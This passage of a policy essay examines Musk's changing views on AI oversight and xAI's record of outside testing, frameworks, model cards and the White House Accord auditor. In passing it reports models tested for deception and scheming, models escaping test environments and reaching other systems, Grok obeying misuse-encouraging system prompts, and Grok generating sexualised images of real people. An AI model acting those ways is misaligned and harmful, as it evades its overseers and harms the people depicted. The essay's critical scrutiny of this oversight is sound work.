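Two days later, at the All-In Summit, the host asked Musk whether he had been agreeing about the danger or about regulation. Musk said he meant the danger. "The danger of AI is very significant at this point," he said, and when many people at Anthropic and OpenAI call their own models very dangerous, "I think we should believe them." He said he had tried to clarify his post on X, but fewer people had noticed the clarification. Coverage had presented him as endorsing a slowdown, but his own explanation was narrower. He then recommended peer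 review, which could start without new laws or a meeting of the United Nations. He also said that more regulation might be necessary over time and that Congress might one day create a regulator.

Trump had meanwhile rejected the idea of pacing AI and called its premise a "sick conspiracy". Grech (2026) complained in *Dario Is Right* that neither Musk nor Altman had defended their position since then. This is unfair to Musk where the danger of AI is concerned, because he described it at length in a conversation on the same day Trump attacked the idea. The complaint is fairer about the slowdown, since Musk did not defend it in that conversation.

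The next day, *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs* (Ruberry, 2026) reported Musk's appeal for the two countries' laboratories to work together. Experts thought Trump was unlikely to reach a sweeping deal when he met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, the following week. On 29 September SpaceX, which now owns xAI, and five other companies signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments that Trump called "morally binding" (Roll Call, *Press Gaggle*, 2026).

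### Has he changed his mind, or his interests?

Musk may have kept the same view and changed only his methods. He has wanted outsiders to examine frontier models since at least 2023, and has supported a state law, a federally supervised body and peer review as ways to do this. Even his preference for companies is not entirely new, since he reportedly expressed it to other guests at Bletchley Park. His hurry also explains some of the change, since rival companies could begin testing next week while Congress might take years.

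Musk's views have changed as well as his methods. Three years after signing the pause letter, he said in the Economist interview that he could not stop AI's progress even if he wanted to (Zhao (赵), *马斯克最新访谈*) and that he would not press an off switch if he had one (cnyes, *馬斯克:AI浪潮無法阻擋*, 2026). He also expected that humans would no longer be in control in ten years (published summary of *Elon Musk on AI*, 2026). If he believes that, he has either given up on long-term oversight or thinks that a fortnight of testing can improve the odds of a good outcome before then.

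A second reading, that Musk has retreated from government oversight, is right about the direction but exaggerates how far he has moved. He told Sunak that government should be the referee, backed SB 1047 nine months later, and by 2026 wanted officials to step in only after the companies' own system had failed. But only days before the Economist interview he had endorsed Hassabis's plan, which includes federal oversight, and in September he did not rule out a regulator. The comparison also starts from his statement at Lancaster House, which was the most favourable to government that he made that week.

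The third reading is that Musk's motive is commercial. Four months after he signed the pause letter, he said his new company, xAI, was "definitely in competition" with OpenAI (McBride and Metz, 2023, *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'*). Peer review would give xAI an early look at its rivals' best models. In August 2026 he reportedly told staff at Cursor, a coding company that SpaceX had bought, that AI will inevitably become impossible for humans to control, and that SpaceX therefore had to build it before anyone else. *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible* (Landymore, 2026), which retells a report in The Information, is openly hostile, but its objection is sound. If nobody will be able to control such a system, it is hard to see what the public gains when Musk's company builds it first.

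Musk's attitude to Anthropic also changed during 2026. Early in the year he was publicly attacking its staff, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*. By September he was agreeing with its chief executive, and SpaceX was selling the company computing power. These sales may have made him friendlier, but they do not explain his support for a slowdown, since a customer that slows down may need less computing power.

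Musk opposes bans on American companies using Chinese models and wants his review system to include Chinese developers. These positions fit poorly with a theory about other AI companies from the investor Roger McNamee, whom Legum quotes. McNamee suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI talk about safety because they want the government to ban cheap open-source competitors, many of them Chinese.

Musk's support for SB 1047 is the best evidence that he has sometimes put safety ahead of business. He had filed a new lawsuit against OpenAI earlier that month, so he may have liked the idea of burdening a rival, but the bill would have burdened xAI as well. He didn't use this evidence at the 2026 trial of that lawsuit, though it would have helped him. When OpenAI's lawyer asked whether he had ever posted about AI regulation, Musk could not say off the top of his head, according to techyes' *Musk's broader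 AI safety commitment (or lack thereof) comes up*.

Commercial interest explains xAI's lawsuits better than it explains Musk's warnings. The company has sued over rules on its training data and on what its users can make, while Musk has mostly supported other people's proposals to check AI for extreme risks. Supporting a proposal is easy, though, and a better test is whether xAI has let anyone check Grok for such risks.

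## Has xAI let outsiders check its models?

xAI has let some outsiders test Grok, but it chooses them, rarely names them and has published little of what they found. Even so, this is an improvement on July 2025, when it released a frontier model without publishing any safety results.

### Promises and a missed deadline

In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, xAI and 15 other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary successor to the testing statement from Bletchley Park. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set a limit on risk, and the company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that limit. The companies also promised to disclose what their models could do and how they had assessed the risks, as Fortune (2025) noted when Grok 4 came out.

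xAI published a draft framework on 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened. Some press reports place the draft at the Seoul summit, which cannot be right, since that meeting took place nine months earlier. The draft applied only to future models that xAI was not yet developing, and the company promised a revised version within three months. That made the deadline 10 May. xAI missed it, and the framework that xAI (2025) eventually produced is dated 20 August, more than three months late.

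xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a model card. It had not disclosed safety tests for earlier versions of Grok, and it did not answer when Fortune asked whether a card existed. Dan Hendrycks, the xAI adviser who directs the Center for AI Safety, said on X that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. The public had only his word for this until xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated 20 August, six weeks after the launch. Other developers have also published model cards late. Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro came out about three weeks after the model.

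### How safe is safe enough?

The next version of the framework, which xAI (2025) last updated on 30 December, shows the company's standards most clearly. Publishing a framework had been a voluntary promise, but two days later a California law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, began to require large developers to publish one and follow it. xAI cited the law and wrote that its framework complied.

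xAI set two numerical limits for releasing a model. The first concerns biology and chemistry. With SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, xAI wrote a set of harmless and restricted questions, and a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted ones. Suppose a model answered exactly 1 in 20, and did so at random. The chance that someone who asked 14 restricted questions would get at least one answer is then:

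1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51, or about even

Models do not refuse requests at random, and one answer is far from enough to build a weapon. But xAI also set a limit that its own models could easily meet. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports that the model refused every dangerous biology and chemistry request in two internal test sets.

The second limit concerns honesty and uses a test called MASK. Researchers give a model a reason to lie, ask it separately what it believes, and compare the two answers. xAI required a dishonesty rate below 50 percent. Grok 4 had already scored 43 percent, so it met the limit without any improvement.

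xAI decided what outsiders could see. The company listed four kinds of information that it "may publish": reviews of whether it was following the framework, benchmark results, measures of how much of its code AI writes, and surveys of its staff. It could redact any of these. It "may also" give unredacted versions to vetted outside testers or suitable government agencies, "as necessities dictate". This passage covers documents, not access to a model. Elsewhere xAI wrote that it might let trusted safety auditors get answers that Grok would refuse to give ordinary users, which would be more useful to a tester than documents.

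xAI also left itself room to release a model despite a bad result, if it judged that the benefits outweighed the risk that a benchmark had identified.

The framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June 2026 is stricter in some ways. It follows the safety chapter of the EU code that the company had signed. xAI now promises to do a full risk assessment at least once a year and to release a model to the public only if it judges the risks acceptable. But it dropped both numerical limits and the section on third-party review. The old limits were weak, but an outsider could have used them to show that the company had broken its own rules, which is much harder when the only test is whether xAI finds the risks acceptable.

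Both versions describe scenarios in which humans lose control of AI as speculative, although Musk himself expects that to happen within ten years.

Employees can also act as a check on a developer, and in December xAI promised to protect those who reported breaches of the framework. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* reports that a former engineer sued the company in 2026, alleging that it fired him for repeatedly raising concerns about Grok's safety and bias.

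### Who has tested Grok?

After Grok 4, xAI published its model cards sooner, but the improvement did not last. The *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) and *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) are dated the day each model came out. The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) is dated 7 April 2026, and in it xAI acknowledges that the model was already available in its apps.

According to that card, however, xAI gave outside evaluators an early version of Grok 4.20. They tested which requests it would refuse, with a focus on catastrophic risks, and examined it for deception and scheming. xAI did not name the evaluators, say how long they had, or report their findings separately from its own.

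xAI published some unflattering results of its own, which suggests it wanted more than good publicity. Businesses that build products on Grok can give it standing instructions, known as a system prompt. When those instructions encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 complied in 32 percent of test scenarios, compared with 16 percent for Grok 4. xAI called this a side effect of making the model better at following instructions. However, Grok 4.20's dishonesty rate on the MASK test fell to 27 percent.

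According to the Grok 4.6 card, from August 2026, xAI gave outside evaluators a version of the model without its usual restrictions so they could measure how well it could hack. This access is valuable because safeguards can hide what a model can do, and someone may later get around them. xAI wrote that the evaluators had corroborated its own results, but again did not name them.

In the same card, xAI thanks 14 outside organisations by name, mostly for running tests of coding, engineering and office work. It credits only one of them, Scale AI, with a safety result, which concerns whether Grok refuses requests about radiological and nuclear weapons. The public cannot tell from the card who checked Grok's hacking skills.

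xAI also wrote that Grok 4.6 was below the framework's safety thresholds for dangerous knowledge. The June framework gives no figures for such thresholds. The December version had one for how often a model answers restricted questions, but none for how much it knows. Readers can see the test scores but have nothing to compare them with.

xAI corrected several results in the model card five days after its original date, including those from its hacking, self-harm and honesty tests. It deserves credit for listing the corrections openly, though an outside reviewer might have caught the errors first.

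SpaceX released Grok 4.7 on 21 September. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reported the company's claim that the model had set a record on HackerBench for blocking malicious requests. HackerBench is SpaceX's internal test, so the company was evaluating its own model a week after Musk had warned against doing that.

It is unclear whether a government has tested Grok before a release. Neither of the 2026 cards names the UK AI Security Institute or its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, though either could be among the unnamed evaluators. The American centre is part of NIST, the US standards agency. According to the December framework, NIST experts helped xAI decide which biological and chemical information its filters should block, but this does not show that anyone at NIST tested a model.

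### The images that the tests did not cover

In late December 2025, people on X began asking Grok to undress women and children in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group extrapolated both figures from a sample of 20,000 images.

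The company first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, so fewer people could use it, but the ability remained. In mid-January it said it had stopped Grok on X from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors that Grok had made.

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation on 12 January 2026 under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to 10 percent of a company's worldwide revenue. The European Commission followed on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which allows fines of up to 6 percent. It was investigating whether X had assessed the risks before adding Grok's features to its service. Opening an investigation does not establish that a company broke the law. Both regulators can demand evidence and impose penalties, powers that Musk's referee lacked in 2023.

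Both investigations concern X, the platform where the images appeared. The two laws mainly cover online services that spread content, so regulators could act quickly partly because Musk's companies had put the model inside a social network. Regulators would have found it harder to act against a developer that only sold access to such a model.

xAI's safety documents would not have given anyone much warning. Its frameworks focus on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The Grok 4.6 card reports that the model complied with none of the child-abuse requests in its tests, but that model produces only text. In the December framework, which xAI updated as the undressing requests were spreading, the company presented Grok's presence on X as a safety measure, because it could watch the public's conversations with Grok and respond quickly. The public did find the problem, but only after Grok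 had harmed people.

Outsiders can also test a released product without the developer's permission. Common Sense Media, an American group that reviews media for families, tested Grok's app, website and X account for its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026). It rated the overall risk "Unacceptable" and criticised Grok's age checks and content moderation. Such testing is independent, but it comes too late to stop a bad release and doesn't let testers examine the model behind the product.

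### Are Anthropic and OpenAI any better?

Anthropic and OpenAI have done more than xAI on external evaluation. In late 2024, the British and American AI safety institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release, then published reports on both models. Both companies have since promised outside evaluators employee-like access, but Musk did not match that promise.

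Independent ratings support this. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, asked a panel of experts to grade eight AI companies in December 2025 on 35 indicators, using public information and a questionnaire. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, while xAI got a D. Musk has donated to the institute, so it had no obvious reason to mark his company down.

Researchers at Stanford University measured only whether developers disclose facts about how they build, test and distribute their models. In their 2025 index, xAI scored 14 out of 100, joint last, against an average of about 40. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* gave it zero on the first indicator, how a developer acquires training data, because xAI had provided no information. The overall score measures how much outsiders can check, not how dangerous Grok is, since a secretive company can still make a safe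 model. Both ratings predate the fuller model cards of 2026.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google sent representatives to a New York City Council hearing on AI safety on 5 October 2026. SpaceX stayed away despite a subpoena, and agreed to testify only after the council said it would ask a judge to enforce the subpoena, according to Bot Mutiny's *SpaceX Agrees to Testify to NYC Council on AI Safety After Subpoena* (2026), which draws on CNBC's reporting. CBS News' *Elon Musk's SpaceX testifies at NYC Council meeting on AI safety* (2026) confirms that the company testified on 16 October.

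Some of xAI's rivals have made promises about oversight that are hardly firmer than xAI's "may". METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes three early safety frameworks in which developers set conditions for halting work on a model. The three companies said only that they intended to explore oversight by third parties or boards.

More openness does not mean fewer accidents either. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all disclosed cases in which their models got out of test environments, and in some cases this led to unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. If xAI has disclosed fewer such incidents, nobody can tell without an outside check whether its models behaved better or whether the company looked less carefully or reported less.

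xAI's own account of its record is positive. In xAI's *Trust & Safety*, the company writes that it tests models throughout development, publishes a detailed card for each frontier model and takes every report of a safety problem seriously. A stronger defence is that Grok has sometimes been less capable than its rivals, and so less dangerous. In April 2026 xAI argued that Grok 4.20 added little cybersecurity risk because it was no better at hacking than other leading models.

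That defence has weakened. According to xAI, by August Grok 4.6 could reproduce 79.7 percent of the known software flaws in a test called CyberGym, compared with 83.6 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 78.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Those figures put Grok roughly level with the models whose makers have accepted more scrutiny.

### The auditor in the White House Accord

By signing the White House Accord in September 2026, Musk committed xAI to four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarised:

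- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment.
- An internal team checks that those controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that problems get fixed.

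The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties. It mentions possible future laws, but Basu (2026) called that reference vague in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start".

It had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House announced that the six companies would each form the internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and to "aim" for a board committee meeting by the same date, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The auditors may start work a month before the standards exist. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that they have no deadline for finishing.

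SpaceX does not appear to have named an auditor by 6 December. The five questions about a referee show what the accord would add to what xAI already does.

| Question | xAI's outside evaluators in 2026 | External auditor under the accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who is it? | Mostly unnamed third parties | An independent auditor or evaluator |
| Who chooses and pays it? | xAI chooses, with no details of payment | The company hires it |
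| What can it see? | An early Grok 4.20, and Grok 4.6 without its usual restrictions | The company's controls, with no stated right to test models |
| When does it look? | Before the final version of Grok 4.20, with no dates for Grok 4.6 | No date beyond the deadline for hiring it |
| What can it do? | Test the model, with xAI deciding what to publish | Report to a committee of the board |

An audit would benefit SpaceX mainly by making outside checks regular. So far xAI has decided for each model what outsiders could test. An auditor would instead examine the whole system of controls and report to directors as well as to the engineers who built it. An audit would also avoid the conflict of interest in Musk's peer review.

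But this auditor would be weaker than the referee Musk described to Sunak in 2023, a government body that could at least warn the public. Under the accord, SpaceX would choose and pay the auditor, and could presumably replace it. The auditor would report to a board committee at a company Musk controls. None of the four layers requires anyone to publish the findings, so the public might never hear of a serious danger that the auditor found and the committee did not act on.

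An audit can still be useful when the company pays for it. Listed companies pay the accountants who check their books. Investors can still rely on the results because the law requires the audit, outside bodies set the standards, the accountants publish their opinion and a regulator inspects their work. The accord includes an auditor but none of these safeguards.
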